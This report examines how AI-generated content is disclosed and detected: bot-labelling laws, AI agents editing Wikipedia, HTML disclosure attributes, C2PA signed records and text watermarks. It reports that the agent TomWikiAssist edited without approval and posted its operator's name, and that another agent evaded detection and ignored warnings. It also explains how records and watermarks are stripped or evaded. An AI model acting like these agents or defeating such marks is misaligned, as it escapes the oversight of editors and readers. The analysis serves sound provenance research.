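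The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, objected to AB 410 on free-speech grounds. The Assembly committee answered that courts routinely uphold disclosure rules. It also made a newer argument, that a traditional bot delivers words its programmer wrote, while even a language model's developers can't fully predict its output. In a 2024 case, Justice Amy Coney Barrett suggested that such technology may weaken the link between what a machine does and a person's right to free speech. The committee also cites the law professor Eugene Volokh and colleagues, who think that a person who meticulously shapes a model's output may still be speaking through it. On that view, a hobbyist who wrote pages of opinions for an agent to express would have a better free-speech claim than one who wrote "report each council vote".

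These replies help to justify labels on bots, but they do not help the anonymous human critic, whose rights do not depend on how language models work. In 2019, Lamo and Calo thought the problem might be manageable for a while, because people could prove they were human by holding a conversation. Language models have made that test useless, so a false accusation of being a bot is now harder to rebut. Courts have had little occasion to settle any of this, because there has been no reported enforcement of the BOT Act.

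### Who had a reason to comply

Few figures exist on how many bot owners followed any of these rules, but the incentives to follow them were very different. On Wikipedia, an unapproved bot risked a block, while approval let an honest owner work faster. Email had no gatekeeper, but the header protected the people who used it. On Twitter and Mastodon, the label suited owners whose readers did not mind automation.

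The BOT Act is aimed at owners who want their bots to pass as human. A seller who invents satisfied customers, for example, would defeat the purpose by labeling them as bots. The state does not control the accounts, and it learns about a hidden bot only if somebody detects it. Owners who comply may even be penalized, because many social networks ban bots outright and, the Knight First Amendment Institute warns, may remove accounts labeled as bots.

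### AI agents under the old rules

In the first week of March 2026, an account called TomWikiAssist began editing Wikipedia articles on AI safety and forecasting and created several new ones. According to The Wikipedian's *TomWikiAssist*, volunteers who check new articles recognised the writing as AI-generated and raised the matter on 6 March. The account replied that it was an agent running on OpenClaw and Anthropic's Claude, and added a notice to its user page. An editor then blocked it. Gizmodo's *AI Agent Runs the 'I'm Being Censored' Playbook After Getting Banned* quotes a later blog post in which the agent conceded that the block was fair because it "hadn't filed for approval".

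The old rules were enough to remove TomWikiAssist, but it is hard to see how it could have been approved under them. Approval depends on a narrow task, such as correcting a common misspelling, that volunteers can judge from a description and a short trial. Even Lsjbot, which had created about a million articles in various language editions by 2013, filled standard templates from databases. According to TomWikiAssist's blog post, its operator told it to edit Wikipedia, but it chose the articles itself and changed them without human approval. A trial on articles about forecasting would show little about how such an agent would handle the biography of a living person.

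Older bots were also fairly easy to spot, because they were fast and repetitive. TomWikiAssist worked at a human pace, and some editors suspected it was a person pretending to be an agent as a prank. One argued that this made no practical difference, since editors would have to respond the same way in either case. Bots are also hard to identify on social networks. Radivojevic and colleagues, whose research the Assembly committee cites, found that bots built on models such as ChatGPT could open accounts that the platforms neither detected nor removed. In another of their studies, most of the roughly 1,000 participants could not tell the bots' posts from human ones.

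Naming the operator worked no better. TomWikiAssist's notice promised that the agent would "take responsibility for verifying the accuracy" of its additions, so other editors had no person to hold to that promise. Days after the block, the agent posted the full name of its alleged operator. Wikipedia strictly forbids revealing an editor's identity, and editors could not tell whether the name was right or whether any person was to blame for the disclosure. An agent's statements about itself can easily be wrong. TomWikiAssist claimed in the blog post that it had been editing for weeks, but according to The Wikipedian, volunteers caught it within days.

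Even a correct name may not be enough, because the bot rules assume that each bot has one operator. On Moltbook, Gal Nagli had one agent register accounts in bulk, and a shared instruction file let the site's owner direct many people's agents at once. One proposal is to replace the name on a user page with cryptographic identifiers for agents.

Later in March, Wikipedia's editors tightened their rules on AI-written text. The previous guideline had only prohibited using AI to write new articles from scratch. Reporters' Lab's *Wikipedia editors adopt stronger rules against AI-generated content* explains that the new one lets editors use a language model to suggest improvements to their own writing and adopt some after review, as long as the model adds no content of its own. Beutler Ink's *Wikipedia's Zero Tolerance AI Policy* puts the vote at 40 to 2 and notes that TomWikiAssist did not prompt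 the change. The rule applies equally to people and agents, so editors still have to recognise AI writing but no longer need to establish whether a person or an agent added it.

That may get harder as agents communicate less than TomWikiAssist did. On 19 March, editors reported a second suspected agent, HermeneuticMind, which had made AI-generated edits to a range of articles, routed its traffic through home internet connections and ignored warnings. It stopped without explanation, and Wikipedia blocked the account.

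In January 2025, users discovered Liv, an AI character that Meta ran on its own platforms and that presented itself as a Black queer mother of two. The Assembly committee's analysis of AB 410 uses Liv to show that people feel deceived when they learn that a bot has replaced a person, and the bill's sponsor called such characters undisclosed. Liv's profile did state that it was an AI managed by Meta, but this label did not correct the invented life story beside it. Meta removed the characters after the criticism.

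In May 2025, Reddit's chief executive, Steve Huffman, said the site would use outside services to confirm that some users were human without learning their names. A month earlier, moderators of its debate forum r/changemyview had revealed that University of Zurich researchers had secretly posted more than a thousand AI-written comments there. Lamo and Calo had considered checks like this in 2019, when none existed, and warned that a prosecutor would not have to accept the result. A check could still help an anonymous critic answer an accusation of being a bot on the site itself. But it shows only that a person was present during the check, and that person can later give the password to an agent.

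## Disclosure labels and signed records attached to a page

A bot label on Mastodon or X describes an account, so it covers everything the account posts. Publishers can also label a single page, or one paragraph of it. The simplest label is a line in the page's code, which anyone can add or delete. A Content Credential is a signed record that software ties to the exact content, so a reader can at least tell whether the content or the record has changed since signing.

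### Labels in a page's code

HTML, the language of web pages, divides a page into elements such as headings, paragraphs and whole articles. An element can have attributes, short pairs of a name and a value that readers normally don't see. Weekly (2026), in *Proposal*, suggested a standard attribute for disclosing AI's part in any single element. A community group at the World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), which publishes many of the web's technical standards, then took up the idea. W3C's *AI Content Disclosure Community Group* describes four degrees of AI involvement, and the group's draft, "AI Content Disclosure for HTML", gives each one a keyword:

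- `none`: people wrote the content without AI.
- `ai-assisted`: a person wrote it with some help from AI.
- `ai-generated`: AI wrote it and a person reviewed it.
- `autonomous`: AI produced it with no human oversight.

Suppose the hobbyist has written one paragraph about parking fines, which the agent copies into every report on the subject. The code of the article could then look like this:

```html
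<article ai-disclosure="autonomous">
  <h1>Council raises parking charges</h1>
  <p>The town council voted on Tuesday evening to ...</p>
  <p ai-disclosure="none">If you think a parking fine is
     wrong, write to the council before you pay it.</p>
  <p>The new charges apply from ...</p>
</article>
```

An element without its own value inherits the value of the nearest enclosing element that has one. The heading and the first and last paragraphs therefore count as autonomous, but the hobbyist's paragraph has its own value, which overrides the inherited one.

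The draft also has a tag for the whole page, which goes in the page's header: `<meta name="ai-disclosure" content="autonomous">`. This suits a page with only one kind of content. It would be risky on the hobbyist's site, because the page has a comment box and the hobbyist doesn't know who or what wrote the comments.

The four values combine information about who wrote the words and whether anyone checked them. That works for the parking article, which nobody read, but less well for the Portuguese essay that the agent translates into English. The value "ai-generated" would hide the hobbyist's part in the essay, and two honest publishers could easily choose different values for it. The blog shkspr.mobi raises similar doubts about a human text that a program has edited and a photo that the camera has enhanced.

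The draft is still far from being a standard. Weekly proposed the group on 2 February 2026, and it held its first public meeting on 11 May. W3C hosts such groups without endorsing their work, and shkspr.mobi has noted little public progress. A different organisation, WHATWG, maintains the HTML standard, which doesn't include the attribute. Browsers ignore attributes they don't recognise, so a reader of the parking article would see no label unless the hobbyist also printed one in the text.

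WHATWG has received a separate proposal for a tag that would describe AI involvement only for the page as a whole. Publishing software could fill in the tag from a single setting, but the hobbyist would have to choose one description for both the agent's report and the human-written paragraph inside it. Weekly presented the element-level attribute as a way to avoid this problem.

Existing HTML can do part of the work of disclosure. In one example, shkspr.mobi puts a chatbot's words inside the `samp` element, which HTML reserves for the output of a computer program, and names the company behind the chatbot as the author. Any site could do this, though few programs would look for it.

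News organisations can label content with a vocabulary from the International Press Telecommunications Council (IPTC), a standards body for the news industry. Its code for AI-generated content is "trainedAlgorithmicMedia". IPTC (2024) defines another code, "digitalCreation", as media that a human made with non-generative tools. The codes describe how content was made but not why, so IPTC deliberately has no term for a deepfake. They also don't record human review, so an article that an editor checked line by line would get the same code as one that nobody read.

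IPTC designed the codes mainly for image and video files, though it also gives examples for text. Websites can use them through schema.org, a shared vocabulary for describing pages to search engines and other programs. According to schema.org's *IPTCDigitalSourceEnumeration*, Google found the codes on fewer than 1,000 domains in July 2026.

### Who gains from an honest label

When Weekly circulated the proposal, Fabien Gandon of the French research institute Inria asked what incentives publishers would have to adopt it, beyond EU regulation. One incentive is that by labeling its AI summaries, a newspaper can keep readers from also discounting the reporters' work printed next to them. A label in the code also lets other programs, such as search engines and crawlers gathering training text, sort the page correctly. And a publisher that discloses AI use has less to fear from somebody discovering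 it. The W3C group's stated purpose is compliance with the EU AI Act, so the legal incentive will probably matter most.

People who run fake local news sites have none of these reasons. They can omit the attribute or set it to "none" on every page, and nobody checks. Readers can't infer anything from a missing label either, because almost no pages have one.

Some values are therefore much more reliable evidence than others. In most cases a reader can believe a publisher who writes "autonomous", because the label usually makes the page less attractive and the publisher has little reason to lie about it. Readers should want more evidence for "none", since that claim favours the publisher. There are exceptions to this pattern. For example, a person who has written something defamatory might use "autonomous" to blame it on an agent.

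### How a Content Credential works

Adobe, Arm, the BBC, Intel, Microsoft and Truepic founded the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA) in February 2021 to write an open standard for signed records. If the hobbyist's website software supported the standard, it would do the following after the agent finished the parking article:

1. The software writes a set of assertions, which are separate statements about the article. One of them must list actions, such as "created" or "edited", and an action can include the IPTC code for AI-generated media.
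2. It computes a hash of the article and stores it in another compulsory assertion, the hard binding, so that any later change to the article will show.
3. It lists the assertions in a structure called the claim and signs the claim with a private key.
4. It adds the certificate that links the key to a signer.
5. If it is online, it can also obtain a signed time from a time-stamping authority. This shows that the article and its record already existed at that moment.

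A Content Credential, technically called a manifest, consists of the assertions, the claim and the signature. C2PA (2025) lists 20 standard types of assertion and allows companies to define more. Without a time stamp, a record becomes invalid when its certificate expires.

C2PA's *Content Credentials* (2026), the specification for version 2.3, separates statements that the signer made from those that the software only gathered. Software can also note where a statement came from, such as a person typing it in. The same signed record can therefore contain a byline that the hobbyist typed into a form and a time from the server's clock, though the evidence for each is quite different. The specification also recommends declaring whether the list of actions is complete.

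An edited file can keep its history. If the hobbyist corrects the wrong figure on Wednesday, the software can create a new record that lists Tuesday's version as an "ingredient". An ingredient can be a parent (the direct predecessor), a component (such as a photo within the article) or an input (something that helped to produce the content). A prompt counts as an input, so the record could in principle contain the hobbyist's instructions and the council's announcement.

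But the chain contains only the sources that somebody chose to declare. The second agent that rewords the article from the feed could list the original as a parent, or it could paste the new wording into a fresh page and record it as "created". Either record would be valid.

### Certificates and the trust list

Anyone can make a key and a certificate, so software that checks signatures also needs a way to tell which certificates to trust. C2PA keeps a trust list of the authorities that issue certificates for signing. Since version 2.0, published in January 2024, the list has been meant for certificates that identify hardware and software, such as a camera model or an image generator.

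To get a product onto C2PA's public list, its maker must sign a legal agreement, provide evidence that the product follows the specification and protects its signing keys, and wait in a queue. The certificate then includes a security level. A hobbyist running free software on a rented server is unlikely to go through this process, and probably wouldn't meet the security requirements with a key stored next to the agent.

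C2PA's *Content Credentials Deployment Guidance* (2026) describes three possible results when a reader checks a file. "Trusted" means the record is intact and the signer is on the trust list. "Valid" means the record is intact but the signer may not be on the list. In the third case, the tool finds no record. If the hobbyist signed the parking article with a homemade certificate, the best possible result would be "valid", which an impostor could also get with a homemade certificate. The hobbyist could pay a signing service instead, but the certificate would then identify the service.

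### Web pages and plain text

C2PA designed the standard mainly for pictures, video and sound, and text was an awkward addition. Older C2PA guidance treated text as unable to hold a record and suggested storing it in a separate repository. Version 2.3 added a method for plain text, and version 2.4, current as of July 2026, added methods for web pages and for structured text such as program code.

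A publisher can put the record in a web page's header or link from there to a record stored elsewhere. The link is the specification's preferred method, according to *c2pa-html*, writerslogic's documentation for a program that does both. The hash covers everything except the record if the record is in the page. If it is elsewhere, the hash covers the whole page, including the link, so changing the link to point to another record breaks the match. Checking software rejects a page with more than one record or link.

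The hash covers the page's exact bytes. Many publishing systems tidy up HTML after an editor publishes a page, and delivery networks, which store copies of pages close to readers, may compress it further. If either changes the style of a quotation mark or removes a space, the hash no longer matches, even though the reader sees the same words. writerslogic advises adding the record after the last such step or using a separate record. A separate record also fails if the page changes later, but the publisher can replace it without changing the page.

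The hobbyist's plain website is easy to sign because the agent saves each article as a finished file. A newspaper that inserts a new advertisement or the reader's name into the page sends slightly different bytes to each visitor, so it would have to sign every version. The comment box causes a different problem because such boxes usually load their comments from the outside company after the page has arrived. The signature then covers the code that loads the comments but not the comments, so the agent's answer about the station car park would be unsigned even on a fully signed page.

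C2PA's method for plain text stores the record as invisible characters at the end of the text. Unicode, the standard that assigns a number to every character, includes 256 variation selectors. A selector normally follows a visible character and sets its form, such as the colour or black-and-white version of a symbol. A byte also has 256 possible values, so the method replaces each byte of the record with one selector.

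This makes short texts much longer. A record of 5,000 bytes becomes 5,000 invisible characters, which take up nearly 20,000 bytes in the web's usual encoding. A 600-word article has about 3,500 visible characters, so adding the record would more than double its length. The agent's one-sentence reply would consist almost entirely of invisible characters, and a comment service with a limit of 2,000 characters would reject it.

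In *Embedded Metadata in “Plain” Text*, a background paper for the committee that maintains Unicode, Constable and Hadley (2026) object that the method uses valid characters in a way that breaks Unicode's rules. They add that Unicode has already deprecated or abandoned several similar uses of invisible characters, such as tags for a text's language, because these can interfere with search and display. They concede that C2PA's placement is unlikely to cause those particular problems. The paper makes no specific proposal, and version 2.4 kept the method.

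### When somebody copies the text

Encypher's *Reference implementation for embedding C2PA manifests in text using Unicode variation selectors* describes the invisible characters as surviving copying and pasting. Encypher sells signing services based on the method, but for a simple copy of the complete text the description is plausible. Most copying on the web is less tidy:

- A reader who copies the first two paragraphs leaves the record behind, because it comes after the last word.
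- A reader who copies the last two paragraphs takes the record along, but its hash is for the full article and no longer matches.
- Someone who retypes the text, or photographs the screen, gets only the words.
- A program can delete the invisible characters in an instant. Encypher's own software returns the clean text whenever it reads a record.

The methods for HTML offer even less protection. When someone copies an article's text, a record in the page's header isn't copied with it. Crawlers often keep only a page's main text, so they would lose both the header and any `ai-disclosure` attributes.

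Checking software can't distinguish a copy that has lost its record from a text that never had one. C2PA's guidance gives both as explanations for the result "no Content Credentials found". C2PA also describes combining the record with a watermark or a fingerprint (a value computed from the content itself), either of which could help find a lost record in a database. A reader can do something similar for an article by entering a distinctive sentence into a search engine, if the original is still online.

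### Adding a person's identity

The signature on a Content Credential usually comes from the maker of the software or device, so it doesn't identify the writer. Version 2.0 of the standard removed identified people from its core, and a separate group took over the work of identifying them. Creator Assertions' *Identity Assertion* (2024) defines an additional assertion that lets a "credential holder" prove control over a digital identity and state what part the named person or other actor played in making the content. A columnist could add one to show that she wrote the column, while the newspaper's software signs the record as a whole.

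That definition doesn't require the holder to be human. If an issuer gave the hobbyist's agent a credential under the name "Town Desk", the agent could add its own identity to each article, and readers could recognise articles from the same source. The credential could help a reader with a complaint only if it also included the identity of whoever operates "Town Desk".

The hobbyist might more easily store a personal credential on the server and let the agent use it. Each article would then carry proof of a real person's identity even if that person had never read the article, and software that checks the proof could not detect this.

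### What a valid signature proves

If the record on the parking article passes every check, a reader knows that a particular key signed these bytes. A time stamp also shows that the article existed by a certain time, and a listed certificate identifies the product that signed it. The rest of the record consists of statements that the signer made or passed on, which are only as reliable as their source.

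C2PA credentials show that the information in them is well-formed, that nobody has altered it and, where a trust list applies, that the signer is on the list. C2PA warns that they don't establish whether the information is true, so an article that gives the wrong parking charge can still have a valid signature.

A signature is equally weak evidence about who wrote the words, because a valid record can't rule out that another person or model wrote the text first. Suppose the hobbyist copies an article from a chatbot into a word processor that signs its documents. The word processor can accurately record that a person created the document in it, even though it can't detect that the text came from a chatbot. Conversely, if a friend writes the article without AI and the hobbyist's agent publishes it unchanged, software that labels everything from the agent as AI-generated will sign a false statement.

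*Verifying Provenance of Digital Media* (Golaszewski et al., 2026), a summary of a longer technical study, concludes that nobody should yet rely on C2PA for journalism, legal evidence or financial disclosures. C2PA had answered some earlier critics in 2025 by pointing out that its certificates are of the same type that browsers and PDF signatures have used for decades, and that its conformance programme now tests products. This is a good answer to the charge that the certificates are inherently unsound, but a properly certified product can still sign whatever its user pastes in.

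Signatures are much better for detecting changes and impostors. If someone copied the parking article, doubled the charges and reposted it with the old record, the hash would no longer match the text. If readers already knew the hobbyist's public key, from the site or earlier articles, they could also reject a forged report signed with a different key. Both checks work best for a publisher whose readers expect a signature and notice when it is missing.

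### Adoption and missing records

C2PA (2026) announced in February that more than 6,000 members and affiliates had live applications of Content Credentials. Dublin Core, an organisation that maintains metadata standards, describes the coalition as having thousands of members, so the figure may include nearly everyone who joined. Far fewer products have passed C2PA's testing programme: 54 products from 31 companies between its start in June 2025 and 14 May 2026, with more than 120 other companies having expressed interest. Makers can also support the standard without taking the test, so the true number of working products is probably between the two figures. Neither figure is broken down into text, images and video.

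Amazon, Google, Meta and OpenAI joined C2PA's steering committee in 2024, and C2PA announced in July 2026 that TikTok had joined as well. LinkedIn and YouTube display Content Credentials on some posts.

Joining the committee doesn't require a platform to keep the records on everything its users upload. Platforms routinely convert uploaded files to save space, and conversion can remove the record. In October 2025 The Washington Post uploaded an AI-generated video with Content Credentials to eight social platforms, and only YouTube told viewers that the video wasn't real. C2PA warns in its guidance that screenshots and re-exported files can lose their records, and tells publishers to work from the original file.

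A record embedded in text as invisible characters can be lost on any service that cleans up what users submit. Comment boxes and chat apps commonly filter these characters because spammers use them to hide words from moderators. A hobbyist can control what happens on a rented server, but once an article moves to a feed reader, a forum or another agent's page, the record survives only if everyone handling it wants to keep it.

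### The risk to anonymous sources

WITNESS, a human rights group that helps people film abuses, has warned since before C2PA existed that records of origin can expose the people who supply evidence. Someone who films police violence may want to prove when and where it happened without revealing their identity. C2PA's specification gives an example of a signed photograph that includes details of the camera and its GPS location. A record like that could lead the police to the person who filmed them, even if it contained no name.

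The C2PA standard protects privacy in several ways. Signing is voluntary, and including an identity is optional. C2PA strongly encourages software makers to let people control what goes into a record. A later editor can also redact an assertion and sign a new record, for example to remove a photo's location before a newspaper publishes the photo.

These protections have gaps. C2PA encourages manufacturers to give users control, but it can't ensure that every phone asks its user before attaching a record. A redacted record has to declare the redaction, so an official can see that somebody removed something and ask about it. Redaction also doesn't change copies that other people already have. Leaving the record off may become less useful as signing spreads, because C2PA advises readers to treat content with a missing record "cautiously". An anonymous source would then have to choose between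 being identifiable and being doubted, much like a human critic under pressure from a bot-labelling law to prove their identity.

Signed text can expose a leaker, a danger that photographs mostly don't have. An employee who pastes part of an internal memo into a message to a reporter also sends the thousands of invisible characters after the last word. If the employer's software gave each recipient's copy a different record, those characters could identify the employee. Encypher already advertises "analytics and tracking for embedded content" to its business customers. A source can remove the characters with a program that strips them, but only if they know that the characters might be there.

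## Watermarks in agent-written text

A Content Credential can get lost when somebody copies an article, because the record is separate from the words. A text watermark is a statistical pattern in the words themselves, so anyone who copies a long enough passage copies the watermark too. Readers can't see the pattern, and it uses no hidden characters. The company that runs the model adds it while the model is writing, so the parking article could carry a watermark without the hobbyist knowing.

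### Green and red words

A language model writes one token at a time. A token is a word or part of a word, and a typical model has a vocabulary of at least 50,000 tokens. At each step the model gives every token a probability, and software then picks one at random, favoring the more likely ones. A watermark changes how the software picks the token.

Kirchenbauer, Geiping and colleagues (2023), in *A Watermark for Large Language Models*, described an early scheme that is still the easiest to follow. For each new token, the software takes three steps:

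1. It combines the previous token with a secret key and uses the result to split the vocabulary at random into a green list and a red list.
2. It adds a fixed amount, δ, to the score of every green token before converting the scores into probabilities.
3. It picks a token using the adjusted probabilities, then makes a new split for the next one.

Suppose the article so far reads "The council voted to", and the only plausible next words are "raise" and "increase", each with a probability of 50%. If "raise" is green, "increase" is red and δ is 2, the probability of "raise" rises to 88%. Readers won't notice, because either word would do. But after "Barack", the model might give "Obama" a probability of 99%. Even if "Obama" is red and every alternative is green, its probability only falls to 93%. The scheme therefore rarely forces a wrong word, but predictable text such as names, quotations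 and computer code carries very little of the watermark.

Anyone with the key can recreate each split and count the green tokens, without access to the model. A writer who doesn't know the key will use green tokens about as often as chance predicts. The test measures how far the actual count is above that:

z = (g − γT) / √(Tγ(1−γ))

T is the number of tokens in the text, g is the number of green ones, and γ is the share of green tokens expected by chance. The numerator is the surplus of green tokens. The denominator is the standard deviation, the typical size of chance variation in the count.

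If half the vocabulary is green at each step (γ = 0.5), a 200-token passage from the parking article would contain an average of 100 green tokens by chance, with a standard deviation of √50, or about 7.1. If the detector counts 130, z is 30 divided by 7.1, or about 4.2. Kirchenbauer and colleagues suggest a threshold of 4, which only about 3 in 100,000 unmarked texts would exceed, so the detector would report a watermark.

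The agent's one-sentence reply about the station car park might have 20 tokens, 13 of them green. The share is still 65%, but z is only about 1.3, and a person writing without the key would produce 13 or more green tokens out of 20 about 13% of the time. The reply would need 19 green tokens to pass the threshold, so a detector can identify the article but not the reply. An investigator with thirty such replies from the same account could test them together as one 600-token text, though the result would mean little if the hobbyist had typed some of them.

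Kirchenbauer and colleagues tried the scheme on about 500 news-like passages of 200 tokens each, using a small open model. At a threshold of 4, they detected 98.4% of the marked passages. Most of the passages they missed were predictable, for example because the model had reproduced memorised text. Repetition can cause human text to be wrongly flagged, because the same pair of tokens always gets the same colour. A human report that repeats "town council" twenty times could contain many green tokens by accident. Counting each repeated phrase only once fixes this.

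### SynthID-Text

Adding δ makes some words more likely than they would be under the model alone, which can slightly reduce the quality of the text. *Scalable watermarking for identifying large language model outputs* (Dathathri, See and colleagues, 2024) introduced Google DeepMind's SynthID-Text, which avoids this by running a small knockout tournament for each token.

For a three-round tournament, the software draws eight candidates for the next word from the model's ordinary probabilities. The same word can appear several times, so the eight might be five copies of "raise" and three of "increase". The secret key and the four preceding tokens determine a score of 0 or 1 for every word in each round. In each round, the software pairs the remaining candidates at random and keeps the one with the higher score from each pair, breaking ties at random. The candidate left after three rounds becomes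 the next word.

A detector with the key recalculates the scores of the words in a text and averages them. Ordinary text should average about 0.5, and marked text should average higher. The experiments generally used 30 rounds, which gives the detector more evidence per word.

The software draws all the candidate words from the model's own probabilities, and the scores are as likely to favour one word as another. Averaged over all possible scores, each word therefore appears exactly as often as it would without the watermark. For a given key and set of preceding words, however, the choice is biased, and the detector picks up that bias. The software leaves the watermark off when the same few preceding words come up again, because applying the same bias repeatedly can make a model repeat itself.

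To test whether watermarking affects quality, Google sent a random share of real Gemini queries to a watermarked model and compared about 20 million responses with and without the mark. Thumbs-up rates differed by 0.01% and thumbs-down rates by 0.02%, and neither difference was statistically significant. In a smaller study, raters compared answers to 3,000 questions side by side and also had no significant preference. This is strong evidence that users don't notice the watermark, but the live test didn't measure how often Google could find marked text after people had edited it and posted it elsewhere.

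Google then added SynthID-Text to its Gemini chatbots and in October 2024 released it as open source, according to Axios' *Google DeepMind open sources its AI text watermarking tool* (2024).

### Which companies mark their text

Few others followed for nearly two years, until the EU began requiring machine-readable marks on AI-generated content on 2 August 2026.

Anthropic took the broadest approach. According to its *How Claude marks AI-generated content*, the company watermarks text from supported Claude models worldwide, including text that customers get through its API or through Amazon, Google and Microsoft's cloud services. Agent software usually uses one of these channels rather than a chat window. If the hobbyist's API key is for a supported Claude model, the parking article will be watermarked wherever the server is and whatever name is on the site.

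As of late 2026, Anthropic lists text watermarks on all these channels for every version of Claude Fable and Claude Mythos, for Opus 4.7 and later, for Sonnet 4.6 and later, and for Haiku 5.5. Four older models have only partial support. Sonnet 4.6 may not mark text reliably if the customer changes the settings that control how randomly it picks words. An agent's operator could change these settings for ordinary reasons and never learn that doing so had affected the watermark.

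Anthropic's *How Claude's text watermark works* (2026) identifies the watermark as a version of SynthID-Text, which Google DeepMind described in a public paper. Anthropic keeps its version's key secret and hasn't disclosed settings such as how many preceding words the software uses. It applies the watermark globally because it doesn't yet have a durable way to limit it by region.

OpenAI held back a text watermark it had built years before announcing a new one, textGrain, in October 2026. According to *Openai chatgpt text watermark cheat detection tool*, an August 2024 article, the company considered the earlier method very accurate but easy for bad actors to get around, and worried that it would stigmatize people who use AI because English isn't their first language. *OpenAI To Watermark ChatGPT Text In The EU, Opens API Opt-In* (Southern, 2026) reported that OpenAI would mark text from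 ChatGPT and its coding agent Codex in the EU, and let API customers opt in.

That choice leaves out much of the text that agents publish. If the hobbyist's agent runs on an OpenAI model through the API, its article will be unmarked unless the hobbyist has turned the watermark on. People who run fake local news sites have as little reason to turn it on as they have to label their pages.

The other two large developers have disclosed less. Mistral published a watermark and a detector in December 2026. Mistral's *Keyrings and TextOrca* reports detection rates of 91–95% when 0.1% of unmarked texts are falsely flagged, but it doesn't establish that all of Mistral's products use the watermark. Meta signed the provider section of the EU's voluntary code on marking AI content, as did Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic starts marking all of Claude’s output worldwide*.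 Signing commits Meta to marking content but doesn't show which text watermark it uses, if any.

### How well detection works after editing

OpenAI's published results are the most useful guide to how a modern watermark performs, because they include edited text. Fan (樊, 2026) interviewed Xiang Li of the University of Pennsylvania, the first author of the textGrain paper, in *AI写的字，开始自带“暗号”*. At a threshold that wrongly flags about 1% of unmarked texts, the detector found the mark in about 95% of 400-token passages on psychology and about 80% of 200-token ones. The mark was harder to detect in mathematical text, because there are fewer ways to phrase it. In another 400-token test, replacing 10% of the words with synonyms cut detection from 92% to 66%, and replacing 25% cut it to 17%.

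Kirchenbauer and colleagues had been more optimistic about edits. They calculated that changing 200 of 1,000 tokens in the most damaging way possible would still leave z at about 6.3. But their example was longer and assumed that every token had originally been green. Real watermarks are weaker because they have to leave the model free to choose the right word.

The false-alarm rate matters as much as the detection rate when somebody checks many texts. If a forum tested 10,000 human-written comments, a 1% rate would wrongly flag about 100 of them, and Mistral's 0.1% would wrongly flag about 10. Kirchenbauer and colleagues' threshold would probably flag none. A stricter threshold also misses more watermarked texts, so a moderator choosing which comments to review might reasonably accept a higher false-alarm rate than a university deciding whether to punish a student.

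According to United Nations University's *Provenance, Not Proof*, the EU code explicitly exempts texts under 200 tokens from watermarking. Most replies that agents leave in comment boxes would be shorter than that.

### Who can check for a mark

A reader fined at the station can't test the parking article for Claude's watermark. Anthropic offers detection as a private preview to eligible organisations, such as regulators, police, media, fact-checkers, independent researchers, schools and civil society groups in the EU. Businesses can also use it if the law requires them to check their own Claude output. Anthropic plans to widen access. OpenAI limits its detector to researchers and professional organisations it has vetted. Stellman (2026), in *Claude Watermarks Your Words, and You Can't Check Them (Yet)*, points out that most people can't test for a mark that is now in much of Claude's text.

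An open watermark detector would help readers, but it would also help anyone trying to remove or imitate the mark. If access is restricted for this reason, the public has to rely on an intermediary. For example, a local newspaper could apply for access and test an article on a reader's behalf.

Even with access, the newspaper would need to ask each company separately, because every developer has its own key and a test for Claude's mark can't find Gemini's. Puccetti (2026), in *Technical Solutions for Marking and Detecting AI-Generated Text Content*, a study for the European Commission, proposes a shared public checker that would pass a text to each company's detector. This would save effort, but the companies would have to agree to it, and it would cover only those that took part.

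In *Watermark Claims Under Test*, Desyatirikov (2026) tried to determine from outside, without the key, whether Claude has a watermark. In the basic test, a model copies a sentence containing a string of digits and then chooses one of four words. A watermark ties each choice to the tokens just before it, so changing the digits should shift the choice consistently. Ten versions of the test found no sign of a watermark in Claude Fable 5.1, although Anthropic lists that model as marked. Experiments on an open model revealed one possible reason. If the software counts the words of the user's prompt as already used, it leaves the watermark off whenever the model copies them, which is where the test is meant to detect it.

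A redesigned test found a large shift on Fable and almost none on two other Claude models that Anthropic wasn't yet marking. But Fable refused 44% of the requests, and refused more often for some digits than others, so the result did not meet the study's own criteria for a positive. After Anthropic started marking the other two models, one of them showed a similar shift with no refusals. That makes a watermark the more likely explanation, though an unmarked open model also produced a shift of about the same size. The method requires querying the model, so it couldn't help anyone who has only a finished article.

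### What a positive result establishes

If a newspaper's test finds Claude's mark in the parking article, a Claude model probably chose many of the words, though somebody may have used a different model that picked up traces of the pattern from marked training text. Either way, the result points to a family of models. Anthropic puts nothing in the mark that identifies a customer or a conversation, so the hobbyist's agent leaves the same mark as any other Claude user, including a person who copies text from a chat window.

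The mark therefore can't show which agent posted the article, who operates it or what that person intended. An accurate report and a deliberate smear would carry the same pattern. At most, investigators can use the mark to work out which company's logs to search.

It is also poor evidence about authorship. The result depends on who or what chose the final wording, as these examples show:

| How the text came about | Likely result of a test for Claude's mark |
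|---|---|
| Claude writes 600 words and the agent publishes them unchanged | Positive |
| Claude translates the hobbyist's Portuguese essay into English | Positive, because Claude chose every English word |
| Claude corrects the commas in an article the hobbyist wrote | Probably negative, because there are too few changes |
| The hobbyist changes a few words in Claude's article | Probably positive, though less certain |
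| Another company's model translates or rewords Claude's article | Unreliable, and often negative |

The answer is the same in the first two rows, even though the hobbyist supplied only standing instructions for the first text but the whole argument of the second. Anthropic acknowledges that a watermark can't distinguish text Claude wrote from text Claude heavily edited.

Unlike a digital signature, a watermark can't reveal small changes. If someone copied the page and doubled the parking charges, the watermark would survive because nearly all the words would be the same. A positive result therefore doesn't show that Anthropic endorses the figures.

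### Why a negative result proves so little

A negative result doesn't show that a person wrote the article. The hobbyist may have used an older model, a model on a home computer, or the API of a company that doesn't watermark API text. The text may have been too short or too predictable to carry a detectable watermark, or somebody may have rewritten it. Software that looks for typical AI phrasing without using a key might still flag the article, but that is a different kind of evidence.

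A negative result can still count against a claim that a particular model wrote a text and nobody edited it. Suppose the hobbyist is accused of writing a defamatory article and blames the agent, saying that a supported Claude model wrote all 600 words and nobody edited them. An unedited article of that length from such a model would usually have a detectable watermark, so not finding one would be a reason to doubt the hobbyist's account. It wouldn't prove that the hobbyist wrote the article, because a different model could have written it.

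Open-weight models are the largest gap in watermarking. Their developers publish the weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, so that anyone can run it. In schemes such as SynthID-Text, the software that picks each word adds the watermark. Whoever runs the model controls that software, so a developer can't make someone who downloads the model leave the watermark on. Researchers have tried to train a watermark into the weights instead. But Puccetti notes that individuals can retrain open-weight models to change how they behave, so a developer can't be sure that such a mark will last.

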